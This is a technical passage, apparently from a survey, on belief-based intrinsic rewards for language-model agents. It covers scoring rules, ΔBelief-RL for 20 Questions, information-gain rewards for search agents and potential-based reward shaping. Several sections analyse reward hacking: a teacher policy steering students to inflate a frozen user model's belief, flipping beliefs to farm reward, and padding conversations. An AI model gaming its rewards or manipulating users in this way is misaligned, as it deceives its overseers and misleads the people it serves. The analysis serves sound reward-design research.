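If the score is the probability assigned to the true user type, a user model that assigns probability 1 to a type that is correct in 60% of cases scores 1 in those cases and 0 in the rest, for an average of 0.6. This is higher than the average it would get by assigning that type its accurate probability of 0.6.

With the logarithmic reward, the honest report averages −0.971 bits. A 90/10 report averages −1.420 bits, and a report of certainty averages minus infinity because it sometimes assigns zero probability to the true type. Underconfidence also lowers the average, to −1 bit for a 50/50 report.

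Statisticians call a scoring rule proper if no report has a higher expected score than the honest one. To see that the logarithm qualifies, let $p$ be the true probabilities and $q$ the reported ones. The honest report's advantage is

$$\sum_u p(u) \log p(u) - \sum_u p(u) \log q(u) = D_{\text{KL}}(p \,\|\, q),$$

which is never negative and is zero only when $q$ equals $p$. The expected score under the plain probability is $\sum_u p(u)\, q(u)$, a weighted average of the true probabilities with the reported ones as weights. This is highest when all the weight is on the most likely type, however slim its lead. Taking the change in score over a turn doesn't affect either result, because the old belief is already fixed when the student's reply arrives.

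The quadratic score, $2q(u^*) - \sum_u q(u)^2$, is also a proper rule. It is a version of the Brier score from weather forecasting. In the example, reporting the honest belief scores 0.52 on average, and claiming certainty scores 0.2. Unlike the logarithm, the quadratic score can't fall below −1, so a single bad turn can't overwhelm the other rewards.

The logarithm has its own advantage when there are many possibilities. Suppose an agent has to identify one word among a million, and a good question raises the probability of the right word from one in a million to one in a thousand. The plain probability rises by less than 0.001, so a reward based on it is almost zero. The logarithm rises by about 10 bits, half of what the agent needs to identify the word with certainty. With only two user types, the difference is much smaller.

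### When the belief is also in training

A proper scoring rule matters most when training adjusts the user model to increase the reward. A user model rewarded with the plain probability it assigns to the true type would learn to report every 60/40 belief as certainty, and the agent could no longer use those reports to decide when to ask another question.

Wan and colleagues avoid this by freezing their user model, the Gemma 7B classifier, so it can't learn to exaggerate. The choice between the probability and its logarithm therefore matters much less. The policy can still influence the classifier's reports through what it says. Suppose 60% of students prefer hands-on work, the belief starts at 60/40, and the policy can push it to 90/10 for every student. The average change in $b(u^*)$ is 0.6 × 0.3 − 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.06, so the plain probability gives a small reward for steering towards the majority,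 while the logarithm falls by 0.449 bits on average. The open question is still the better choice under the plain probability, because it would earn 0.151 from a user model that updates correctly. But if the policy had no informative questions left, it could gain by making the user model overconfident.

The opposite arrangement, in which the reward itself trains the belief, is almost a decade older. In *Towards Information-Seeking Agents*, Bachman, Sordoni and Trischler (2016) built agents that explore a picture by asking "questions", each of which reveals a block of 4 by 4 pixels. After each question, the agent updates a prediction about something it can't ask about directly, such as whether the person in the photograph is wearing a hat. The extrinsic reward can be the log probability that the prediction gives to the true answer. The agent also receives an intrinsic reward for each question,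 equal to the increase in the log probability it gives to the actual picture as a whole. This is differential log accuracy with a picture in place of a user type.

Training in this system makes the agent more likely to repeat questions that led to high rewards. It also adjusts the predictions directly so that they score better on the answers the agent has received, and this adjustment requires a proper scoring rule. If Bachman and colleagues had used the plain probability as the score, the prediction network would have learned to predict a hat with certainty whenever the evidence made one slightly more likely than not.

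The agents learned to ask useful questions. In a test on photographs of celebrities, an agent identified the requested attribute correctly in 83.1% of cases after two questions, which revealed less than 1% of the picture, and in 87.1% after 20. An agent that chose blocks of the picture at random reached 76.5%, and a network that saw the whole picture reached 88.3%. In a test with coloured shapes, the agent judged statements such as "the blue triangle is above the yellow diamond" with 96% accuracy after 20 questions, compared with 71% for random questions. These comparisons don't separate the contribution of the intrinsic reward from that of the task reward.

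Bachman and colleagues also assumed that the answer to a question never changes. This suits pictures better than people, because a block of pixels doesn't depend on how the agent asks about it, whereas a person's answer can.

### Learning to play 20 Questions

*Intrinsic Credit Assignment for Long Horizon Interaction* applies this reward to language models, in a setting closer to conversation. Its training method, ΔBelief-RL, rewards an agent for asking questions that make it more confident in the correct answer. The researchers trained two versions of Qwen3, with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, to play 20 Questions. A larger model, Qwen3-14B, knows a secret word and answers yes or no. The agent has 20 turns to guess the word, without a list of candidates. After practicing on example games, the agents trained on 1,000 words, and the researchers tested them on 433 others.

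The trainer measures the belief using the agent itself, without a separate user model. It adds the phrase "Is the secret" to the conversation so far and calculates the probability that the agent would continue with the correct word. This is roughly the chance that the agent would guess correctly if it had to guess now. The calculation gives $b_t(u^*)$ directly, without requiring a probability for every other word in the language.

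The reward for a turn is

$$r_t = r_{\text{game}} + \lambda \max\left(\log \frac{b_t(u^*)}{b_{t-1}(u^*)},\, 0\right) + r_{\text{penalty}}.$$

The first term is 2 for every turn of a game the agent wins. The middle term is differential log accuracy with negative values set to zero, and its weight $\lambda$ is 0.1. The penalties are 0.05 per turn, 1 for a repeated question and 5 for an invalid one. The agent plays 16 games for each secret word, and the trainer compares the reward for each turn with the rewards for the same turn in the other games. A good fourth question can therefore get more credit than a poor one even if the agent loses both games.

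Before training, the researchers checked whether their measure of belief was sensible. They let DeepSeek-V3.2, a much larger model, play the game and measured how the small models' belief in the secret word changed as they read the transcripts. On average, this belief rose steadily, and it rose faster in games that DeepSeek won. In another test, an agent wrote eight candidate questions each turn and asked the one whose answer would most increase its belief in the secret word. Choosing questions this way increased the win rate at every model size tested. Part of that improvement is unsurprising, because the selection uses the secret word and so also favours any candidate that happens to guess it.

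Training with the belief reward then beat training without it. The main comparison is with StarPO, an existing method that gives a whole game one reward:

| Share of games won | 1.7 billion parameters | 4 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| After example games only | 9.97% | 13.34% |
| StarPO | 16.54% | 24.36% |
| ΔBelief-RL | 24.80% | 33.72% |

The paper gives the last figure as 35.65% in some other comparisons. DeepSeek-V3.2, which had no special training for the game, won 14.35%. The agents trained with ΔBelief-RL also stopped repeating questions sooner and needed fewer turns. With up to 50 questions allowed, the larger one won 26 percentage points more games than its StarPO counterpart, although neither had trained on games longer than 20 turns. Replacing the model that answered the questions made little difference. The success rate was 31.18% with one larger model and 37.64% with another.

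Faster growth in belief may not fully explain the improvement. The larger agent's belief in the secret word grew faster after training with ΔBelief-RL than after StarPO. The smaller agent's belief grew at about the same rate after either method, but that agent still won more games with ΔBelief-RL.

### What happens when losses cost nothing

The researchers set negative belief rewards to zero so that an agent would not lose reward for a temporary fall in confidence. When they tested the full logarithm, one of several alternatives, large negative values could outweigh the reward for winning and made training unstable. The raw changes ranged from about −22 to 24, so even at a weight of 0.1, the largest rise earned 2.4, more than the reward of 2 for winning. Training collapsed when the weight was 0.5 or higher.

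In the teaching example, however, the negative values remove the incentive to steer. Suppose the teacher again pushes every student towards hands-on work. If losses count as zero, the teacher receives 0.848 bits from half of the students and nothing from the others, an average of 0.424 bits. The honest open question gives 0.848 bits for the 45% of students who clearly state their true preference, an average of 0.382 bits. Steering now brings slightly more reward than asking, even though the reward still uses the true type.

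Flipping the belief back and forth also becomes a way to gain reward. The teacher loses nothing when the belief in the true type falls from 0.9 to 0.1, and gains 3.17 bits each time it rises back to 0.9.

20 Questions is less exposed to these problems because the answers depend on a secret word, not on a wish to be agreeable, and the penalties for repeated questions and extra turns discourage flipping. The researchers report no sign of either exploit. But a designer who applied the method to a teacher with agreeable students would have to keep the losses in some form, perhaps by limiting their size or using a bounded rule such as the quadratic score.

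### From guessing words to helping customers

The researchers also tested the trained agents on tasks they had not practised. In one, the agent had to guess a person's home city. The larger agent's success rate on a single attempt was 12.6 percentage points higher than its StarPO counterpart's, and the smaller agent's was 3.6 points higher. In a murder mystery, the larger agent led by 28.5 points and the smaller agent by 24.5.

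Two tasks were closer to the work of a dialogue agent. In a customer-service task, the agent had to diagnose a product fault and propose the right repair. The larger agent led by 11.13 points and the smaller by 5.06. In a personalization task, the agent questioned a simulated user about their background and preferences before answering a request. ΔBelief-RL improved the score by up to 15% over earlier methods. This is encouraging for dialogue because agents that had learned to ask questions in a word game then asked better questions about users. However, the users were simulated, and the agents received no belief reward for learning about them.

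In one customer-service conversation, a dialogue agent got stuck on something like a noisy television. The customer's car shook when idling because of a worn engine mount, but the StarPO agent spent its last 17 questions on the car's make and model. The simulated customer had no fixed answer and described the car at various times as a Honda, a Toyota Corolla, a Toyota Camry and a Honda CR-V. The agent could have kept asking indefinitely, because the answers kept changing without bringing it closer to the fault. A reward for belief in the correct repair would have given it little for these questions, since knowing that the car is a Honda or a Toyota doesn't make a worn engine mount much more likely. The agent trained with ΔBelief-RL found the fault on its tenth question. The researchers selected these conversations as illustrations, so they don't show how often either behaviour occurs.

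*Intrinsic Credit Assignment for Long Horizon Interaction* lists the need for a known correct answer during training as a limitation. It also warns that rewarding belief in one reference answer may make an agent's output less varied when several answers would be acceptable.

### The same reward for search agents

Most work on this reward concerns agents that look things up, where question-and-answer datasets supply the correct answers. In *Information Gain-based Policy Optimization*, Wang, Dai and colleagues (2025) trained agents to answer questions by searching the web. After each search, the trainer adds a stock sentence saying that there is now enough information to answer, followed by the correct answer. The reward is the change since the previous turn in the policy's average log probability for the tokens of that answer. At the end, the agent also receives a score based on how many words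 its answer shares with the correct one.

Wang and colleagues call this change "information gain", although it is an accuracy-based reward. It differs from the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the new belief from the old, though the two have the same average when beliefs are calibrated. Later work on search agents also uses the name. *A$^2$TGPO* (2026) rescales a per-turn information-gain signal so that early and late turns have comparable weight, and *Information Gain-based Rollout Policy Optimization* (2026) uses one to favour informative searches when the number of searches is limited.

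Wang and colleagues tested each part of their reward separately on seven sets of questions:

| Average score out of 100 | 3 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for the final answer only | 32.3 | 51.9 |
| Reward for belief in the correct answer only | 34.6 | 53.5 |
| Both | 48.9 | 60.2 |

The belief reward did slightly better on average than the final-answer reward, even when used alone. By contrast, InfoPO's information reward, which doesn't use the correct answer, achieved little without a task reward. The tasks were different, so this is only a rough comparison. At both model sizes, the belief reward alone was better on all four sets of questions that require several facts, and worse on all three that usually require only one. One would expect this if its main benefit is to identify which steps of a long search were useful.

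Wang and colleagues conclude that the reward is not subject to reward hacking, because training on it alone did not collapse. This is fairly weak evidence, since an agent can exploit a reward without its training collapsing. Web search is also harder to exploit than conversation, because a page about a composer's birthplace won't change to match what the agent says.

Wang and colleagues also compared rewarding the logarithm of the probability with rewarding the plain probability. The logarithm scored 60.2 against 59.4 with the larger model and 48.9 against 48.0 with the smaller one, an advantage they attribute to numerical stability. The belief comes from the policy, so it changes during training, but the trainer treats each reward as a fixed number and doesn't adjust the weights to increase it directly. This removes much of the incentive to exaggerate the belief, which may be why the choice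 of scoring rule made so little difference.

A reward based on the correct answer also depends on the label being right. One training question asks who wrote *Childhood*, and the dataset's answer is Leo Tolstoy. The agent found a book with the same title by Nathalie Sarraute, which is a valid answer to an ambiguous question, and received a reward of −0.81 for the turn. A reward for the final answer would also have marked it wrong, but the belief reward penalizes the search as well. Wang and colleagues identify such questions as the main reason their agent did worse on 3.6% of test questions than the one trained only on final answers. A teacher would have the same problem with a student who enjoys both stories and experiments but is labeled "stories".

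### Different wordings and a frozen judge

The probability of an answer depends on its exact wording. An agent that has become sure of "He is Albert Einstein" may still give a low probability to the dataset's answer, "Einstein". Hu and colleagues avoid this problem because they group answers by meaning. Their training reward uses only the correct group, $c^*$, so it doesn't pay for confidence in a wrong one:

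$$r_t = \log p(c^* \mid \text{question and evidence}) - \log p(c^* \mid \text{question alone}).$$

The baseline here is what the agent would answer without the retrieved evidence, rather than its belief one turn earlier. Each estimate uses 12 sampled answers, and a second language model identifies which are equivalent.

A model with 3 billion parameters averaged 34.6% accuracy over seven sets of questions when this reward had a weight of 0.6, the best setting, and 29.9% when the weight was zero. Accuracy was only 31.5% at 0.4 and 30.4% at 0.8, but it was higher again at 0.2 and 1.0. This irregular pattern suggests that chance accounts for part of the differences. The experiment varied only the weight, so it supports the accuracy-based reward but doesn't show how much worse the entropy version would have been.

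Designers must also choose whose belief to measure. Wang and colleagues use the policy's own belief, so the same search can earn a different reward later in training. Dou (2026), in *CIGPO*, measures the log probability of the correct answer under a frozen copy of the original model. Dou argues that this makes the reward reproducible and stops it from drifting as the policy changes. It also requires no extra model, because the training method already keeps a frozen copy to limit how far the policy moves. The copy can't become overconfident during training, but it also can't get better at using the evidence that the policy finds.

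Dou's agent chooses which documents to read from a fixed collection. After 200 training steps with the belief reward, it scored 0.518 on a measure of word overlap. An agent rewarded only for its final answers peaked at 0.430 and then collapsed, until all its outputs broke the required format. The two agents were level at step 50, at 0.429 and 0.430, so the belief reward's advantage came from keeping training stable rather than from faster early learning. Collapse was more likely than usual in this setting because the agent made only two attempts at each question, and ties in reward are more common in such small groups. The experiment covers one small model and one dataset.

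The belief reward was also an imperfect indicator of success. It totaled 4.06 on average for successful attempts, but still 2.10 for unsuccessful ones. Between steps 100 and 200, the share of answers that exactly matched the correct one fell from 24.2% to 15.0%, while the word-overlap score rose.

Xie et al., in *TIPS*, also take the belief from a model other than the policy. They reward a search agent when a teacher model's likelihood for the correct answer rises. A policy with 7 billion parameters trained this way gave exactly correct answers 11.8% more often, in relative terms, than one trained with PPO, a standard method. Their reward is a form of potential-based shaping, which leaves the best policy unchanged under certain conditions.

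## What potential-based shaping does and does not guarantee

An agent given extra rewards for progress towards a goal can learn to keep collecting them without ever reaching the goal. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, describes a 1998 experiment in which Randløv and Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away. The agent learned to ride in circles around its starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres.

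### Rewarding the change in a potential

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a kind of added reward that avoids this. The designer gives every state $s$ a number $\phi(s)$, its potential, which can be any measure of how promising the state is. Each step from $s$ to $s'$ then earns an extra

$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\phi(s') - \phi(s),$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. A cyclist gains potential on the way towards the goal and loses it on the way back, so without discounting a full circle earns nothing.

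Ng and colleagues prove that a policy is optimal with this extra reward if and only if it is optimal without it. They also show that any other form of added reward may lead to a worse policy, unless the designer knows more about the task.

Let $Q^*(s,a)$ be the total reward an agent can expect if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and acts optimally from then on. Klassen's version of the proof shows that shaping changes this value to $Q^*(s,a) - \phi(s)$. Because $\phi(s)$ doesn't depend on the action, the best action in each state stays the same. Shaping subtracts the same amount under any other policy, so a nearly optimal policy also remains nearly optimal.

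A teacher agent can't see the student's type, so it doesn't know the full state. For problems like this, Eck, Soh and colleagues (2013) defined the potential over the agent's beliefs in *Potential-Based Reward Shaping for POMDPs*. They studied planners that look a few steps ahead before each action. In one test, an agent could check rocks of unknown quality, collect them for +10 or −10, and leave the area for +10. A planner with a short horizon tended to take the certain reward for leaving. It did much better when the potential favoured reducing uncertainty about the rocks first. Eck and colleagues state that optimising the shaped reward also optimises the original one, and outline the argument.

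Wan and colleagues base their differential rewards on this result. Their potentials are $b(u^*)$, $\log b(u^*)$ and the negative entropy $-H(b)$. In their experiments they multiply the new potential by the discount factor $\gamma$, so differential accuracy is $\gamma b_{t+1}(u^*) - b_t(u^*)$.

### Why most of the bonuses cancel

Write $\phi_t$ for the potential after $t$ turns. The discounted bonuses of a three-turn conversation add up to

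$$(\gamma\phi_1 - \phi_0) + \gamma(\gamma\phi_2 - \phi_1) + \gamma^2(\gamma\phi_3 - \phi_2) = \gamma^3\phi_3 - \phi_0.$$

Every potential between the first and the last appears once with a plus and once with a minus. For a conversation of $T$ turns,

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t\big(\gamma\,\phi(b_{t+1}) - \phi(b_t)\big) = \gamma^T\phi(b_T) - \phi(b_0).$$

The shaping rewards form a telescoping sum, so for a dialogue of a given length, their total depends only on the starting and ending beliefs.

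Suppose the teacher's belief in the student's true type rises from 0.5 to 0.9 in the first turn and then stays there. The formulas of Wan and colleagues give these totals:

| Intrinsic reward | Lesson of one turn | Lesson of ten turns |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy in every turn, no discount | 0.4 | 4.0 |
| Change in accuracy, no discount | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Change in accuracy, $\gamma = 0.95$ | 0.355 | 0.039 |
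| Fall in entropy, $\gamma = 0.95$ (bits) | 0.554 | 0.719 |

In the teaching task, Wan and colleagues gave intrinsic rewards a weight of 9, so under the per-turn accuracy reward each extra turn at 0.9 accuracy was worth 9 × 0.4 = 3.6 before discounting. This helps explain why their policies learned to prolong conversations under such rewards. In *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) give the same warning about repeated bonuses in general. They add that even a bonus the agent can earn only once may change which course of action it prefers.

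Rewarding the undiscounted change in accuracy removes the incentive to pad the dialogue or flip the belief back and forth. A belief that moves from 0.5 to 0.9, down to 0.1 and back up to 0.9 earns 0.4 in total, the same as one that moves straight from 0.5 to 0.9. If falls count as zero, as in *Intrinsic Credit Assignment for Long Horizon Interaction*, the total is 1.2.

With discounting, the shaped rewards depend slightly on the lesson's length, as the last two rows of the table show. Holding the belief in the true type at 0.9 gives a reward of 0.95 × 0.9 − 0.9 = −0.045 per turn, so differential accuracy favours shorter lessons. The entropy potential is never positive, which reverses the sign. Holding a 90/10 belief gives about 0.023 bits per turn, a small reward for padding that is absent without discounting.

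### What the last turn leaves behind

A teacher that steers every student towards hands-on work still gains 0.531 bits from the fall in entropy, although a shaped entropy reward should be harmless if shaping leaves the best policy unchanged. This is partly because the policy can influence the term $\gamma^T\phi(b_T)$ through the final belief.

*Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example in which this term changes the optimal policy. An agent chooses between two exits. One gives a reward of 100 and has a potential of 10, while the other gives no reward and has a potential of 1,000. If the starting potential is zero, the shaped rewards are $100 + 10\gamma$ and $1000\gamma$. For any discount factor above 10/99, or about 0.1, the second is larger, so the agent should take the exit with no reward.

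The theorem holds in tasks that never end because later shaping losses eventually offset the agent's earlier shaping gains. In the example above, the teacher lost 0.045 for each turn in which its belief stayed at 0.9. If the lesson went on this way forever, the discounted losses would add up to 0.045/0.05 = 0.9, which equals the teacher's potential. If the lesson ends, the teacher avoids the remaining losses.

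Grześ's solution is to set the potential to zero at whatever state the episode ends in. The same state can keep its usual potential in episodes that continue. For the teacher, the last bonus then becomes $-\phi(b_{T-1})$, and the total is $-\phi(b_0)$ whatever happens in between. Under the entropy potential, that total is 1 bit for every lesson that starts at 50/50, so a teacher that steers its students earns the same intrinsic reward as one that asks them what they like.

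Leaving out the last bonus, as Grześ suggested earlier, doesn't work because the sum then ends one turn sooner and leaves $\gamma^{T-1}\phi(b_{T-1})$, which the policy can influence just as easily.

Wan and colleagues set the value model's prediction after the last turn to zero, but they do not state the same condition for the potential. If they applied their formulas to every turn as written, the final potential term remained in the return. In a ten-turn lesson, ending with a 90/10 belief instead of 50/50 would then be worth $0.95^{10} \times 0.531$, or 0.318 bits. Multiplied by the weight of 9, this is about 2.9 with base-2 logarithms or 2.0 with natural logarithms, while the extrinsic reward has a weight of 1. The bonus would be the same if the 90% belief were in the wrong type.

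The final term can also be the entire reward. *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026) describes a shaped reward for language models that uses a score for reasoning quality as its potential. The potential of the question alone is zero, so the bonuses for a complete response add up to the score of its final state. The method therefore skips the intermediate scores and adds only the last one.

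The problem fades as the conversation gets longer, since $\gamma^T$ shrinks towards zero. According to Grześ, later work by Eck and colleagues proves that the policy is unchanged as the horizon approaches infinity. *BAMDP Shaping* (Lidayan, Dennis and Russell, 2024) shows that an agent maximising the shaped reward over $k$ steps loses at most $2\gamma^k\phi_{\max}$ of the original reward over those steps, where $\phi_{\max}$ is the largest size the potential can have. With a discount factor of 0.95 and a potential no larger than 1, the bound after ten turns is 1.2, which rules out very little. The bound takes 104 turns to fall below 0.01.

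### When the extrinsic reward ignores the student

Setting the final potential to zero keeps the best policy under the extrinsic reward the same, even if that policy is poor. In the teaching task of Wan and colleagues, the reward model's score doesn't depend on the student's preference. Suppose the score is 0.9 for a good experiment and 0.8 for a good story. The best policy under that reward is then to give every student an experiment. A potential-based reward with a final potential of zero can't change that, even if it is computed from the student's true type.

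The guarantee that shaping leaves the optimal policy unchanged conflicts with one reason for adding the intrinsic reward. Wan and colleagues hypothesise that curiosity can produce a personalised agent even when the reward model ignores the user. If personalisation brings no extrinsic reward, the agent would learn it only if the intrinsic reward changes the optimal policy or training stops before reaching that policy. A surviving final term might help. Under an accuracy potential, it rewards the teacher when the user model ends the lesson with a correct belief about the student. The user model also takes the teacher's lines as input, so teaching in the student's preferred style could also increase the probability it assigns to the correct belief.

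The guarantee is more useful in the other task, where an agent recommends exercise to simulated clients. The extrinsic reward in that task compares the recommendation with the right answer for each client, so the designer has good reason to keep the best policy unchanged.

### What training finds before the optimum

The theorem covers which policy is best but doesn't guarantee that training will reach it. Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, studied learners that keep a running estimate of each action's value. A learner that receives shaping rewards makes the same updates as one that receives none but starts with the potential built into its estimates. A potential therefore works like a first guess about which situations are valuable. With the entropy potential, the guess is that certainty is valuable, whichever type the agent is certain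 of. Enough experience would correct this guess, but training may stop while the policy still reflects it.

Wan and colleagues considered only checkpoints, or saved versions of the policy, from the first 30,000 training steps. For the teaching task, they picked several with the highest intrinsic reward and, from those, chose the one with the best conversation quality. The theorem doesn't cover this kind of selection, which directly favours intrinsic reward.

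A potential can also satisfy the theorem's conditions without helping the agent learn. Lidayan and colleagues trained an agent to drive a car out of a valley, a task in which the car first has to back up the opposite slope to gain speed. The agent lost 1 point per time step until it reached the goal. When it also received a reward for its distance from the bottom of the valley, it learned to avoid the goal and keep collecting that reward. Using the distance as a potential preserved the best policy but didn't speed up learning, possibly because the car lost reward whenever it rolled back. A potential based on the greatest distance so far, which doesn't fall when the car rolls back, helped the agent reach the goal sooner.

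Correct shaping should give some training methods hardly any guidance. If the final potential is zero, the discounted bonuses from turn $t$ onwards add up to $-\phi(b_t)$, which is already fixed when the teacher chooses its next utterance. A method that credits the utterance with the plain sum of later rewards therefore learns nothing from the bonuses about which utterance to choose. The course notes *Reward Shaping* make the related point that shaping does not change how much worse each action is than the best one. Shaping can still help a method that relies on a value model, because the model's early predictions are poor. Wan and colleagues combine the two methods, but their setting of 0.95, on a scale where 1 means the plain sum, is close to using the plain sum alone. If their shaped rewards had a large effect, the final potential left in those rewards may account for much of it.

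### A potential that depends on the hidden type

The theorem for beliefs requires the potential to be a function of the belief alone, but $b(u^*)$ also depends on the student's true preference, $u^*$. Two students can produce the same transcript and the same 90/10 belief in favour of stories, yet the potential is 0.9 for the student who likes stories and 0.1 for the other.

One could try to repair this by averaging over the types, using the belief itself as the weights. For the logarithmic potential, the average is

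$$\sum_u b(u)\log b(u) = -H(b),$$

which is the entropy potential. The repaired reward satisfies the theorem, but it no longer depends on the truth.

A better repair uses the full state $(s_t, u^*)$, where $s_t$ is the transcript. The policy doesn't see $u^*$, but the trainer does and can calculate $\phi(s_t, u^*)$. The following argument is a derivation from the telescoping sum, not a result that Wan and colleagues state. The true type stays the same throughout the conversation, so for each student the bonuses add up to

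$$\gamma^T\phi(s_T, u^*) - \phi(s_0, u^*).$$

If the final potential is zero, only the second term is left. It varies from student to student, but the policy can't affect it. Averaged over all students, shaping lowers the expected reward of every policy by the same amount, so the ranking of policies doesn't change, even among policies whose only input is the transcript.

The bonuses still cancel if the user model's beliefs are poorly calibrated, or even wrong about every student, as long as the model always produces the same belief from the same transcript. A frozen user model meets that condition.

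### Why the divergence does not qualify

Wan and colleagues list the information-gain reward among those without a guarantee. No potential could produce it. Without discounting, a potential-based reward must add up to zero whenever the belief returns to where it started, but the learner in the fair-coin example earned 1.268 bits when its belief moved from 50/50 to 90/10 and back. With discounting, a belief that doesn't move has zero divergence, so $\gamma\phi(b) - \phi(b)$ would also have to be zero, which is possible only if $\phi(b) = 0$. The same is true of every belief, and a potential that is zero everywhere gives no reward.

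Lidayan and colleagues classify information gain as potential-based, but they define it as the undiscounted fall in entropy rather than the KL divergence between the old and new beliefs. The two rewards have the same average when beliefs are calibrated. They differ when a policy can move a naive user model's beliefs at will. Moving the beliefs away and back then earns the 1.268 bits under the KL definition and nothing under the entropy definition.

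### Potentials over everything the agent has learned

The curiosity rewards for mazes and video games depend on everything the agent has seen during training, so a potential over the current state can't express them. Lidayan and colleagues extend the theorem to such rewards by using a Bayes-adaptive Markov decision process (BAMDP), whose state includes both the agent's current state and its whole history of observations, actions and rewards. A policy in a BAMDP is a complete learning algorithm, because it determines how the agent acts after any possible experience.

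They prove that an added reward is guaranteed to preserve the best learning algorithm if and only if it is the discounted change in some potential over these histories. This result concerns the design of learning algorithms. For the more usual case, in which one algorithm trains one policy, they prove a weaker guarantee, which also requires that the potential have an upper limit and never fall during training. The final term remains here too, but as the potential approaches its limit, no policy can raise it much further. The best policy under the shaped reward then comes arbitrarily close to the best one under the original.

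In one demonstration, an agent faced 100 levers, only one of which gave a reward. The potential was the number of different levers it had tried. This led the agent to try more levers, and it still settled on the one that gave the reward. A bonus for varied behaviour that was not potential-based kept it switching between that lever and the others.

Lidayan and colleagues apply the same idea to the noisy-TV problem by splitting the curiosity reward into two potentials. One is the best accuracy the world model has reached so far on a fixed set of examples, which watching static can't keep raising. The other is the prediction error of a fixed model, and the original theorem ensures that staying in front of the screen can't maximise the total.

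A belief about a user doesn't meet the conditions for the weaker guarantee. It can become less certain during a conversation, and it resets to 50/50 with each new student, so the potential repeatedly falls. Setting the final potential to zero is therefore the remaining way to preserve the best policy. Lidayan and colleagues object to an earlier method that cancels all the bonuses at the end of each episode, because what an agent has learned about its environment remains useful afterwards. This objection hardly applies to a teacher that meets a different student in every lesson, since knowing one student's preference doesn't help it predict the next one's.

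## Testing six rewards on simulated students and exercise clients

Wan and colleagues trained agents with six intrinsic rewards on two tasks. In the exercise task, an agent recommends exercise to simulated clients and earns the extrinsic reward only if the recommendation suits the client. In the teaching task, the extrinsic reward doesn't depend on the student's preferences. Rewarding certainty worked almost as well as rewarding accuracy in the exercise task, but in the teaching task it produced teachers that did very well with one type of student and failed with the other.

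### Four models, one of them learning

Each training conversation involves four language models. The policy, the only one that learns, talks to a user simulator. After every exchange, the user model reads the transcript and outputs its belief, which the trainer converts into the intrinsic reward. A reward model reads the finished conversation and produces the extrinsic reward. The policy trains on the weighted sum of the two rewards. In the teaching task, the user model is the Gemma classifier with about 7 billion parameters, and the other three are Gemma models with about 2 billion each.

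The simulated student and the reward model both come from Shani and colleagues. The student was trained to imitate the students in Education Dialogue, and the reward model was trained on comparisons between lessons. For each training lesson, Wan and colleagues pick one of the two learning styles at random.

The frozen user model can't adapt to a policy that has learned to mislead it. The baseline is a policy trained with the extrinsic reward alone, using the method of Shani and colleagues, so comparing the other policies with it shows what each intrinsic reward adds.

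To compare the six rewards on the same change in belief, suppose there are two user types and the belief moves from 50/50 to 90/10. The table gives each reward for that turn, without discounting, first when the 90% is on the true type and then when it is on the wrong one. The last column gives the reward for one more turn in which a correct 90/10 belief doesn't change. The number of user types is $n$, and rewards with a logarithm are in bits.

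| Name | Reward for a turn | 90% on the true type | 90% on the wrong type | One more turn, no change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffAcc | $b_{t+1}(u^*) - b_t(u^*)$ | 0.4 | −0.4 | 0 |
| DiffLogAcc | $\log b_{t+1}(u^*) - \log b_t(u^*)$ | 0.848 | −2.322 | 0 |
| DiffEnt | $H(b_t) - H(b_{t+1})$ | 0.531 | 0.531 | 0 |
| Acc | $b_{t+1}(u^*) - 1/n$ | 0.4 | −0.4 | 0.4 |
| Ent | $\log n - H(b_{t+1})$ | 0.531 | 0.531 | 0.531 |
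| InfoGain | $D_{\text{KL}}(b_{t+1} \Vert b_t)$ | 0.531 | 0.531 | 0 |

In this example, only the accuracy-based rewards (DiffAcc, DiffLogAcc and Acc) turn negative when the 90% is on the wrong type. Only Acc and Ent reward a turn that doesn't change the belief.

### Advising 200 exercise clients

For the exercise task, Wan and colleagues gave every simulated client 20 attributes, including age, occupation, personality, hobbies and physical limitations. A fixed rule uses five of these to determine which of eight exercise strategies is right for the client. For example, a team sport might be right for an extrovert who likes being outdoors. The other 15 attributes don't affect the answer, but are included because real people also mention irrelevant details. Gemini 1.5 Pro, a larger language model, wrote a backstory for each client from the attributes, and the simulator's instructions include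 this backstory to keep the client's answers consistent.

The user type in this task is the right strategy for the client, so the agent's belief consists of eight probabilities, one for each strategy. This belief barely changes when the client describes one of the 15 irrelevant attributes, such as a hobby, so all six rewards give the agent little reason to ask about them. An agent rewarded for unpredictable replies, by contrast, would gain as much from asking about hobbies as about a bad knee, even if only the knee affected the recommendation.

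One question is rarely enough to identify the correct strategy for a client. Wan and colleagues show two conversations between a client and a scripted adviser in which the user model's belief settles on the correct strategy over four or five turns.

The clients were split into 800 for training and 200 for testing. The success rate is the share of test clients who received the right recommendation. The margins in the table are 95% sampling margins, calculated from the success rates and the number of test clients.

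| Policy | Clients advised correctly | Success rate | Margin (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 108 | 54% | ±6.9 |
| Baseline | 137 | 68.5% | ±6.4 |
| Ent | 164 | 82% | ±5.3 |
| DiffEnt | 168 | 84% | ±5.1 |
| Acc | 168 | 84% | ±5.1 |
| DiffLogAcc | 172 | 86% | ±4.8 |
| DiffAcc | 175 | 87.5% | ±4.6 |

All five of these rewards helped. The weakest, Ent, beat the baseline by 13.5 points, with a margin of 8.4 points for that difference. DiffAcc beat the baseline by 19 points, with a margin of 7.9.

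The differences among the five are too small to distinguish from chance. DiffAcc led Ent by 5.5 points, with a margin of error of 7.0, and led DiffEnt by 3.5 points, with a margin of error of 6.8. DiffEnt and Acc advised the same number of clients correctly. An 80% chance of detecting a true gap of 3.5 points would require about 1,560 test clients per policy. No entropy reward did better than any accuracy-based one. This suggests that accuracy-based rewards may be better, but if all five were equally good, the two entropy rewards would still come last about one time in ten.

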